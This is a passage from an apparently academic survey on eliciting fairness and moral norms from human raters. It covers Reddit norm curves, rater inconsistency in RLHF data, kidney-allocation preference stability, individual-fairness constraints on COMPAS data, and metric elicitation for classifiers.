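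Ordinary pairwise comparisons reveal the shape of the approval curve, but not where approval turns into disapproval, because the Bradley–Terry scale has no natural zero. Raters who compare keeping ten dollars with keeping nine will mostly choose nine, although they consider both inappropriate. A machine trained on such answers could rank the two actions, but could not determine that it should avoid both. To supply that information, raters would also have to say whether each option was acceptable.

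### ValueScope: reading norms from votes

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, drew return potential curves for 13 communities on Reddit, a discussion website where users vote comments up or down. The communities discussed politics, science, finance or gender. The researchers studied the politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length of comments from 2019 to 2023. They did not study fairness, but the horizontal axis could in principle show how much of a sum someone shares.

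The researchers used pairwise comparisons to place comments on the horizontal axis. The language model GPT-4 judged which of two comments was, say, more formal, and a smaller model learned to imitate its judgements. A comment's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For the vertical axis, the researchers trained a model for each community to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, given the post's title and the time. Shown two comments, these models picked the one with more votes about 74% of the time.

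A formal comment may be popular for reasons other than its formality. The researchers therefore had a language model write five versions of each comment, from very casual to very formal, with the same content. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted votes from 2 to 5, so they attribute the three extra votes to the change in formality.

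The curves mostly matched what the communities say about themselves. Readers of the political forums liked neutral and formal comments about equally, but their approval fell steeply as comments became casual. Members of r/askscience, whose rules forbid jokes, preferred serious and supportive comments more strongly than members of a forum that parodies it did. All the communities approved more than they disapproved, though the political ones approved sparingly. People also adjusted to the forum they were in. Users of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profane jargon and risky trades, wrote more politely and formally when they commented in r/stocks.

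Park and colleagues also tested whether intensity and crystallisation in the years before 2021 predicted how norms shifted afterwards. Norms shifted more when members felt strongly but disagreed. Together, the two measures explained between 9% and 28% of the variation in these shifts, depending on the dimension, so they are at best rough predictors. Still, the result suggests that a reward model fitted to a contested norm could go out of date sooner than one fitted to a norm everybody shares.

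Voters do not know they are taking part in a study, which is an advantage, but they are also not answering a specific question. An upvote may mean "this is appropriate", "I agree" or "this made me laugh". Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the curves are based on predictions about text that never appeared on Reddit. The researchers discarded a third of the rewrites, and people who knew the communities judged that 71% of the remaining ones they checked were fit to post, compared with 91% of the originals. Votes also come only from people who choose to vote, and the data do not identify moderators as a separate group, although they help to shape a community's norms.

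### Answers without an opinion behind them

A better question cannot help if the rater has no view to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of language models have spent years refining how to combine people's answers without checking whether those answers are preferences. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the pattern of answers, which is a reason to let raters say that they cannot compare two options, as Christiano and colleagues did.

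Ghafouri and colleagues place non-attitudes at one end of a range. *Constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, are further along. A rater may think about the recipient's poverty today and the giver's hard work tomorrow, and judge the same division differently. Her answers carry some information because both considerations are real, but another setting might bring out a different consideration. *Measurement artefacts* come from the task, as when a rater misreads the instructions. A *genuine preference* is a view the rater actually holds, even if it is weak or half-formed. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix tasks that cause artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

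A single answer does not show which kind it is, so they propose four tests of consistency:

- **Time:** does the rater give the same answer when the item returns later?
- **Framing:** does she give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not?
- **Order:** does she choose the same option when the two swap places?
- **Related items:** do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

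Researchers tested whether ratings stayed consistent over time in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Of 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same reply at least 15 points apart, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

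These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers had selected only inconsistent answers. They also classified the answers partly by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of these as constructed preferences and none as a non-attitude. If fairness is similar, the greater danger is that raters improvise a view from whatever the question brings to mind, though four cases are very weak evidence.

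One test of framing effects used the dataset behind *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. On pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

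With fairness, it is harder to say which wordings are equivalent. In Krupka and Weber's two games, "give three dollars" and "take two dollars" lead to the same seven–three split. If a rater approves of one and condemns the other, a researcher who cares only about final amounts would say she has failed the framing test. Krupka and Weber would say she has correctly reported a norm, because norms govern actions as well as their results. Hardly anyone would defend the difference in the reactor example, but whoever designs a test for the dictator game must first decide whether the norm governs actions or only results.

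### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from the PluriHarms data flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of requests. They also report that it shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but in their more detailed analysis, that figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. The average for everyone lies between the two, so removing the less consistent half would move it by only about half as much.

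The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters per request and taking the majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Any split of the raters would probably flip some verdicts, because a small change in who votes can tip a close one. The simulation shows that the choice of raters matters when only five people judge each request, but it is weaker evidence that the more consistent raters gave better verdicts.

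The researchers measured inconsistency by sorting the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. They did not ask anyone the same question twice in this part of the study. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous will have widely spread ratings without contradicting herself. The measure may therefore overstate the inconsistency of people who pay attention to circumstances, as raters of fairness often have to do.

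Removing inconsistent raters would also change the standard of harm. More consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful on average (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency biasing the results towards permissiveness, but someone who thinks the permissive raters were right could equally say that filtering biases the results towards strictness. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so excluding a particular group would not have solved the problem. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

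*PluriHarms* interprets the same data more favourably, treating disagreement as a real difference between people. It finds that predictions tailored to individual raters were considerably more accurate than predictions of a consensus. Noise unrelated to the rater could not have produced this gain, so a good part of the disagreement must reflect something lasting about the raters, which could be their values but also their habits in using a 100-point scale.

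### Consistent answers to different questions

A rater can be consistent and still judge something other than what the researchers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Without it, an average across the groups mixes answers to different questions.

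Raters may also mean different things by "fair". Suppose that Anna bakes eight loaves and Ben bakes two, and raters compare dividing ten coins equally with dividing them eight to two. One rater always calls the equal division fairer, and another always chooses pay in proportion to work. Asking them again would confirm these answers, but it would not show whether the raters disagree about what Anna should get or only use the word "fair" differently.

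More specific questions can help separate disagreement over the word from disagreement over norms. Both raters will probably agree that five–five is more equal and that eight–two better rewards work. If they also agree on how to divide the coins, the word caused their disagreement, and the researchers should change the question. If they still disagree, they hold different norms. Researchers could write such questions by adapting the freeform criteria that Torne and colleagues used for robot arms, where raters judged speed and carefulness separately.

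Psychologists also have statistical methods for finding questions that work differently in different groups. In one, *differential item functioning* analysis, researchers match people from two groups who have similar overall scores on a set of questions, then look for individual questions that the matched people still answer differently. Such a question may mean something different to one of the groups, and interviews in which raters explain how they understood it can reveal what. These checks need more questions and raters than repeating a few items does, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a full programme including them would raise the cost of collecting answers by at least half.

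### Asking the same moral question twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) that researchers usually survey people's moral preferences only once. They studied how much people's judgements about who should receive a kidney change over time, but their groups had fewer than 50 participants.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed every attention check. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including number of dependent children, years of waiting and drinking before diagnosis. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled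 so that people would not recognise the pairs. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time.

Participants' answers were least stable when the choice was hard. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers to the other pairs, which gave every patient a priority score for that person. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers about them. People who weighed many details also gave less stable answers than those who relied on one or two. This is roughly what one would expect if participants had real preferences but applied them imperfectly.

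Some participants appeared to change their standard as well as their answers. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Depending on the type of model, the error rate in predicting choices was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the most stable people. Models fitted to one session from the unstable group also tended to become less accurate over time.

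Other raters came to rely on fewer details over time. They may have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

Difficulty may not fully explain why people change their answers to moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared judgements of sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people means harming others, with answers to two standard questionnaires about morality. These dilemmas are hard by design, yet the judgements were about as stable as the questionnaire answers on three different measures. The study also found that changes in judgement were not easy to explain. A summary by researchers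 who retested such dilemmas, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports no evidence that the difficulty of the cases accounted for the instability.

### When a wavering answer still helps

An unstable answer can still be useful. If a rater chooses the equal split in three out of four sessions, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.1 points higher than the alternative, which is a reasonable description of someone who leans towards equality without being sure. The model is designed for choices that vary. If a rater always gave the same answer, the model couldn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. On the least stable of Keswani and colleagues' pairs, people departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, which corresponds in the model to a gap of about 1.4 points between the two options. A rate of 6% corresponds to a gap of about 2.8 points.

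*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a small study, tested whether people's moral choices were transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The choices of all 28 participants were compatible with noisy expressions of a single transitive ranking, but this model performed poorly when it allowed only low error rates. People may therefore have had stable rankings and still given answers that departed from them quite often.

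Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an option chosen 75% of the time can reveal a weak preference worth training on. They object to treating all variation as weak preference, because it can also come from having no preference or from irrelevant features of the question. If a fifth of raters choose at random between two divisions of money, and 73% of the others favour equality, the overall share falls to about 68% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 point to about 0.8, but the equal split still wins. Random answers can do more harm on a 100-point scale with a cut-off, because they pull the average towards the middle and may move it across the cut-off.

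Irrelevant features are worse because they can push many answers in the same direction. If tired raters tend to pick the option on the left, and the equal split always appears there, collecting more answers only makes the mistake look more certain. Showing the options in random order, as Keswani and colleagues did, stops the bias from favouring either division. Randomising the wording works the same way, but only if the wordings mean the same thing, which is disputed for "give" and "take".

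Reading wavering answers as a sign of weak preference also assumes that the preference does not change over time. Suppose that a rater chooses the equal split in all five sessions of one week and the seven–three split in all five sessions of the next. Each option wins half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores them equally, as it would for someone who had no preference. But this rater had a definite preference each week and changed her mind between them. Only the order of her answers shows this, so researchers who want to use wavering answers need to repeat some questions and record when each answer was given. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least twenty other items in between, which they expect to add 5% to 10% to the cost.

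## Learning fairness by comparing how two people are treated

Raters can compare two people instead of two behaviours. A lender might ask them whether Alice should have at least as good a chance of a loan as Bob. Engineers can then treat the answer as a limit on what the trained system may do, instead of turning it into a score. Most research of this kind concerns *classifiers*, programs that sort people into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and those who do not.

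### Similar people, similar treatment

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed the principle of *individual fairness*, that similar people should receive similar treatment. *Group fairness* instead compares averages, such as the shares of men and women who get loans. A bank that approves 30% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants satisfies one kind of group fairness, even if it refuses a woman and approves a man with the same finances.

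Let h(x) be person x's chance of a favourable decision, and d(x, x′) the distance between two people, which is small if they are similar. Individual fairness then requires:

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le d(x, x')$$

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 70% and 90%.

The formula does not supply the distances, so someone has to decide how similar applicants are and express it as a number. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) argues that this requirement has kept the principle from being used in practice. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives an example from academic hiring. Successful researchers in machine learning usually have more citations than successful researchers in programming languages. An expert may recognise a much-cited machine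 learning candidate and a less-cited programming languages candidate as equals, but she would struggle to write a formula for the distance between any two researchers.

Ilvento proposed approximating the distances from the answers of a human arbiter, who must know the subject well and be free of explicit bias. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tested several algorithms that learn distances from people's judgements about criminal defendants. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) used the Bradley–Terry model to fit distances to answers about which of two people a third person resembles more.

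### Four answers about a pair

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) does not use distances. It starts from the observation that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can recognise an unfair case. Its example is the 2018 US Open tennis final, in which the umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she had said to him. Another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty, and that umpires had sometimes given him a "soft warning" first.

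In the framework, a rater can give one of four answers about a pair. If h is the chance of lenient treatment, the answers become the following constraints:

| Rater's answer | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Fairness requires nothing for this pair | none |
| Williams should do at least as well as Blake | h(Williams) ≥ h(Blake) |
| Blake should do at least as well as Williams | h(Blake) ≥ h(Williams) |
| Both should receive the same treatment | both of the above |

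The one-sided answers go beyond individual fairness, which can only require that two people receive similar treatment. The framework also does not assume that a rater's answers are consistent with one another. If she wants Alice to do at least as well as Bob, Bob at least as well as Carol, and Carol at least as well as Alice, the system can satisfy her by giving all three the same chance.

Satisfying every constraint exactly might make the classifier useless, so Jung and colleagues allow two tolerances. One of them, γ (gamma), applies to each pair. Suppose a rater wants Williams to be treated at least as well as Blake, but Blake gets lenient treatment 80% of the time and Williams only 50%. The gap is 0.3, so if γ is 0.1, the excess violation is 0.2.

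The tolerance η (eta) limits the average excess over all the pairs in the questions, after weighting each by the share of raters who want the constraint:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\; h(x_i) - h(x_j) - \gamma\big) \le \eta$$

Here A is the set of ordered pairs, and w is the share of raters who think person j should do at least as well as person i. Jung and colleagues add a third player, John McEnroe, who is treated leniently 90% of the time. Half of the raters think Williams should do as well as Blake, and 70% think she should do as well as McEnroe. Three players make six ordered pairs. With γ at 0, the average is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072, which is above a limit of 0.07. With γ at 0.1, it falls to 0.052 and the umpire meets the limit, although Williams's chance of leniency is still 40 percentage points below McEnroe's. Because η limits an average, a system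 can satisfy it while treating a few people much worse than the raters wanted.

### A game between accuracy and fairness

The software looks for the most accurate classifier that stays within both tolerances. It runs a game between two algorithms, an error-minimiser and a constraint-enforcer. In each round, the enforcer sets a penalty for every constraint, and raises it if the system has been breaking that constraint. The error-minimiser then picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. A penalty on the Williams–Blake constraint makes leniency towards Blake increase this total and leniency towards Williams reduce it. The enforcer also sets a penalty for exceeding η.

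While the penalty is low, the error-minimiser may keep favouring Blake because this is more accurate. Once the penalty is high enough, the error-minimiser switches, and the enforcer can lower the penalty again. The finished system chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. If Blake received leniency in eight out of ten rounds and Williams in seven, their chances of leniency are 80% and 70%, a difference that a γ of 0.1 allows.

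Jung and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the system's error is close to the lowest possible and the constraints nearly hold. The proof assumes that the error-minimiser always finds the best classifier. In their experiments it used a faster approximate method, and the game still converged, typically within 1,000 rounds. The constraints apply to the chances of each decision rather than to the actual decisions, so they would allow a coin toss like the robot's with the two parcels.

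### Forty-three students judge defendants

The researchers tested the method on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The records come from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Two research teams then showed that a tool cannot in general meet both standards if the groups have different rearrest rates. Choosing a group measure therefore means favouring one standard over the other, which is one reason to ask people about individual cases instead.

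The raters were 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with their sex, age, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether police had arrested them again within two years. The study used only part of the framework, asking just whether the two defendants should be treated equally. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a student could ignore race, or could discount a black defendant's record because she believed that police arrest black people too readily.

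For each student, the researchers trained a classifier on all 5,829 records, with η at 0 and different values of γ. Without fairness constraints, the best classifier made the wrong prediction for 32% of defendants. With the constraints, the error rate rose to as much as 50%. The software could remove much of the unfairness for some students with almost no loss of accuracy, but for others it could do little better than mix the most accurate classifier with random guesses.

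The number of constraints explained part of this variation. At a γ of 0.3, students who demanded equal treatment for more pairs tended to get less accurate classifiers (the correlation was 0.69). But among students with about 16 constraints, error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points. The total number of constraints predicted the error rate better than the number of constrained pairs in which only one defendant reoffended, even though treating such a pair equally forces a mistake.

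Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints from the 43 students. They set γ to 0 and loosened η until the software matched the lowest error rate possible without constraints. At that point, it violated the average constraint by about 25%. The researchers take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the conflict with accuracy.

This reading is correct if the classifier gives each defendant a definite yes or no, because it then breaks each constraint either completely or not at all. But the most accurate classifier conflicts, by definition, only with the constraints it breaks, so the informative finding is how many it broke, which was about a quarter. The result doesn't show whether the students had made mistakes on those pairs or felt most strongly about them. If developers dropped that quarter as noise, the remaining constraints would allow the same classifier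 they would have built without asking anyone.

The study has other limits. The researchers measured errors on the same records they had used for training, and the students had no stake in COMPAS. Jung and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to change policy, and suggest that prison inmates, for example, would be more relevant raters.

### Linking people who deserve the same

At about the same time, Lahoti and colleagues recorded judgements about pairs in a *fairness graph*, a network that links people who are equally deserving. Raters can link two people by judging them similar for the task, or they can sort people into classes of equals. When two groups are hard to compare, raters can rank the people within each group, and the software then links people at the same level across the groups. The top tenth of machine-learning researchers would then count as equal to the top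 tenth of programming-language researchers, even if their citation counts differed.

The software uses the graph to redescribe each person as a short list of numbers, z. It chooses these numbers to minimise:

$$(1-t)\sum_{i,j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\, W^X_{ij} \;+\; t\sum_{i,j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\, W^F_{ij}$$

W^X is large for pairs of people with similar records, and W^F is 1 for pairs linked in the fairness graph and 0 for others. Each sum penalises moving such pairs apart, and the designers choose the weight t between 0 and 1. An ordinary classifier then learns from the new descriptions and can be applied to newcomers without asking raters about them.

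In one experiment, software predicted which American neighbourhoods were violent. The links between neighbourhoods came from residents' star ratings of safety for about 1,500 neighbourhoods. The software's predictions for linked neighbourhoods agreed 59% of the time when it used the ratings of only 10% of the training neighbourhoods, and 68% when it used all of them. Even a small number of judgements helped, though residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood's safety.

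For COMPAS, the researchers linked defendants without collecting human judgements about pairs, because they considered it virtually impossible for people to compare black defendants with others without bringing in historical bias. They ranked defendants within each group by the risk scores that COMPAS had already given and linked those at the same level across groups. The resulting classifier had nearly equal error rates for the two groups. But the method assumes that two defendants at the same level are equally deserving even if one is much more likely to reoffend. Some people would accept this as a correction for past injustice and others would not, but the researchers did not ask anyone about it.

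Disagreement among raters is also harder to represent in a fairness graph. Jung and colleagues give a constraint more weight when more raters want it. Lahoti and colleagues assume that raters largely agree about who is equally deserving, and acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when raters do not.

### Panels that object to decisions

Judging pairs in advance can waste raters' time on cases the system would have treated fairly anyway. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, instead have a panel of *auditors* review the system's decisions as it makes them. In each round, a group of people arrives, the system sets each person's chance of a favourable decision, and the panel reports one pair it considers unfair, if any. The auditors never have to state a distance. In the model, each auditor has a largest acceptable gap between the two people's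 chances for every pair, and objects when the actual gap exceeds it by more than a margin α.

The designers choose what share of the panel must object before a complaint counts. Suppose a bank gives Alice an 80% chance of a loan and Bob 50%, and α is 0.1. Five auditors would accept gaps of 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. The actual gap is 0.3, which exceeds the three strictest auditors' limits by more than α, so those three object. Their complaint counts if the rule requires a majority, but not if it requires four votes. The threshold can be anything from one auditor to the whole panel. The auditors' task is the same whatever the threshold, so designers can use one set of objections to compare several rules. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to other ways of combining the auditors' reports.

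Bechavod and Roth also account for missing feedback, which affects many real decisions. A bank finds out whether a person repays only if it has approved the loan, so it may never discover that it wrongly refuses people like Bob. Bechavod and Roth proved that a system can still learn to do almost as well, in both accuracy and fairness, as the best fair policy chosen in hindsight. These guarantees are mathematical, and the study did not test whether real auditors reliably notice unfair pairs or whether a bank could afford to convene a panel for every round.

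### People do not always treat similar defendants alike

Raters may demand that others treat similar people equally but fail to do it themselves. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) reanalysed an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 crowdworkers each read descriptions of 50 defendants from the COMPAS data and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Telukunta and Nadendla grouped similar defendants and checked whether each worker made the same prediction for everyone in a group. No worker did so for every group, though most did for 80% to 90% of groups.

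The result does not show that the workers were unfair by their own standards, because they were asked to predict crimes, not to judge what would be fair. They may also have disagreed with the researchers about who was similar. Elsewhere, the paper treats everyone aged 25 to 45, or everyone with one to three prior offences, as alike, but a worker could have had a reason to distinguish a 26-year-old from a 44-year-old. On the other hand, each worker judged only 50 defendants, so many groups were probably small, and small groups are easier to treat consistently.

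### Who is similar, and how similar must their scores be?

Since 2025, researchers have looked more closely at what people mean by "similar". *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 234 Americans saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a program had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. In one pair, both had 15 earlier arrests and a violent but non-felony charge, and their records differed by one conviction. Participants said whether the different labels were fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

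Individual fairness requires the same label for similar defendants, so if these defendants really were similar, participants should have called their different labels unfair. But 54% of answers were "fair" when participants saw only criminal histories, 54% when they also saw the defendants' sex, 56% with race and 58% with age. The differences between these conditions were not statistically significant. Participants may have considered one extra conviction important, or they may have accepted unequal treatment of similar people.

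Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a measure of similarity should take account of age and sex but ignore race. The ratings alone do not support this conclusion, which relies partly on legal arguments and partly on optional written explanations. Of the 66 explanations that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend different labels, often arguing that a younger person has more years left to offend. None of the 13 that mentioned race used it this way. The researchers also paid a bonus for judgements in line with common sense, which, like Krupka and Weber's matching bonus, may have discouraged unusual views.

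Timing can matter too. Two defendants may have the same number of arrests, but one may have had them all ten years ago and the other last year. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) examines whether people judge similarity more by such totals or by how they changed over time.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates two questions that Jung and colleagues' study had combined, which defendants are similar and how much their risk scores may differ. Ten annotators first judged which pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data were similar, and agreed moderately well. A formula fitted to their judgements was then used to classify pairs as similar. Thirty black and 30 white respondents saw such pairs with risk scores between 0 and 1, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. Acceptance fell to 50% at a gap of about 0.04 for the median black respondent and about 0.06 for the median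 white respondent. The statistical tests did not establish a clear difference between the panels, and because each panel judged defendants of its own race, any difference could come from either the respondents or the defendants.

Shah also calculated how far scores must change when a system moves from one community's standard to another's. Suppose that four people have scores of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the old community allows neighbouring scores to differ by at most ⅓. The new community allows the first two people, and the last two, to differ by at most ⅙. Moving each score by 1/12 can satisfy the new community, but it widens the middle gap to ½, which breaks the old standard. Scores of ⅙, ⅓, ⅔ and ⅚ satisfy both standards, but the first and last scores then move by ⅙, twice as far. With more people, keeping the old standard can multiply the largest change by up to half the number of people,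 so satisfying two standards together may require large corrections even when each alone requires only small ones.

Researchers have also applied the idea beyond decisions about people. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) instructs a language model to give similar scores to similar medical exam questions. The constraint mainly makes the answers consistent, since the model is comparing questions rather than people who could be treated unfairly.

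### When both people are treated wrongly

A system can satisfy constraints on pairs without treating anyone differently. Shah trained a classifier that predicted reoffending correctly for 68% of defendants but violated the tolerances for 22% of similar pairs. He then moved every score towards 0.5, leaving it at a tenth of its original distance. Scores of 0.3 and 0.7 became 0.48 and 0.52. This removed the violations, but every defendant stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that detained everyone above 0.5 would make the same decisions as before. Only the probabilities got worse, because they were now all close to 0.5. A limit on gaps between scores therefore protects people only if their treatment depends on the scores themselves and not just on which side of a cutoff they fall.

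Constraints also protect only the pairs designers choose to include. Shah notes that if raters compare people only within their own community, a system could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking any constraints.

Even a complete set of pairs could not express the complaint that both people had been treated wrongly. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After the campus protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, he reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. A rater comparing Morgenbesser with another protester could truthfully answer that both should be treated the same, but the police could meet that requirement by hitting both or neither.

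Jung and colleagues deliberately ask raters only how people should fare relative to one another, and let the accuracy objective determine what each person gets. But accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes. In the COMPAS data, these are new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A student who thought that police had unfairly targeted two defendants could demand that the system treat them equally, but she could not say that it rated both defendants' risk too high.

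Philosophers call a judgement *non-comparative* if it concerns what someone deserves regardless of how others fare. In *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2021), an auditor decides what outcome each person should receive, and the system counts as fair if its outcome is always within a distance ε of the auditor's. Suppose a bank approves one of two equally qualified applicants and refuses the other, although neither merits a loan. Someone comparing the applicants would object to the difference and would be satisfied if the bank either approved both or refused both, whereas the auditor would say that it should refuse both.

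If the auditor treats similar people alike, a system that stays close to her judgements will too. Suppose she would give two similar applicants chances of 70% and 75%, and the bank is always within 10 percentage points of her. In the worst case, it gives them 60% and 85%, a gap of 25 points. In general, if the auditor's outcomes for similar people differ by at most δ and the system is always within ε of her, the system's outcomes for them differ by at most 2ε + δ. Staying close to her judgements also means that the system can copy her prejudices, and Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge that the method fails if the auditor discriminates.

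Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual justice, the legal idea that each case must be judged on its own merits, contradicts individual fairness. A rater can still judge one person's treatment on its own or compare it with another's, as she can with divisions of money. To judge whether a high-risk label is acceptable, she would need to know what it leads to, because a few extra meetings with a probation officer are easier to justify than months in jail before trial.

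## Learning rules for dividing scarce goods

When two patients need the only available kidney, a system needs a priority rule to decide who gets it. Constraints on pairs of people do not provide one, because they only limit how differently the system may treat the two people. To learn a priority rule, researchers ask people to compare outcomes or whole decision systems. The researchers then infer which trade-off would explain those choices.

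### Asking which program is better

Suppose a bank must choose between two programs for approving loans. Its applicants belong to groups A and B, which contain equal numbers of people who would repay. Program 1 wrongly refuses 10% of these people in group A and 30% in group B. Program 2 wrongly refuses 24% and 26%. Program 1 makes fewer of these mistakes overall (20% against 25%), but its error rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 for Program 2.

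*Metric elicitation* uses such comparisons to find out how someone weighs different kinds of mistake. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced it with the example of a doctor who considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm but has never put a number on the difference. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, added differences between groups. They assume that the rater judges each program by its cost. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the cost is:

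$$(1-\lambda)\,(a_1 FP + a_2 FN) + \lambda\,\big(b_1 |FP_A - FP_B| + b_2 |FN_A - FN_B|\big)$$

For the bank, FP is the share of unreliable applicants that a program approves, and FN is the share of reliable applicants it refuses. The *a* weights measure how bad each mistake is, and the *b* weights measure how bad each gap between the groups is. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the gaps matter compared with the mistakes.

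If only wrongful refusals matter and both of their weights are 1, program 1 has a loss of 20(1 − λ) + 20λ and program 2 has a loss of 25(1 − λ) + 2λ. Program 2 has the lower loss whenever λ is above 5/23, or about 0.22. A rater who chooses program 2 shows that her λ is above that value, and a question about two other programs can narrow the range further.

Finding all the weights is harder because of the absolute differences, which change direction depending on which group is worse off. Hiranandani and colleagues get around this by controlling which programs the rater sees. They begin with programs that treat both groups identically, so the gaps vanish and only the *a* weights can be learned from the answers. Then they show programs that make the same decision for everyone in one group, such as refusing them all, and vary the treatment of the other group. This fixes which group has the higher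 rate, so the *b* weights can be learned from the answers. To find λ, they have the program decide at random for one group and vary its decisions for the other.

At each stage, the software can calculate the best program for any weighting. It takes five evenly spaced weightings, asks the rater to compare the best programs for each neighbouring pair, and keeps the half of the range that her answers indicate. Four questions therefore halve the uncertainty about one weight, but the software goes through the weights several times because they affect one another.

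By the paper's formulas, two groups and yes-or-no decisions require about 550 questions at the precision used in its experiments. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, but that number rises quickly with more groups and possible decisions. Five groups and five possible decisions require more than 200 weights and about 68,000 questions. The experiments used no human raters, only simulated ones with randomly generated weights, which the method recovered closely. On four real datasets, the recovered formulas also ranked 100 programs almost exactly as the true formulas did, and came closer to the true rankings than standard measures such as accuracy.

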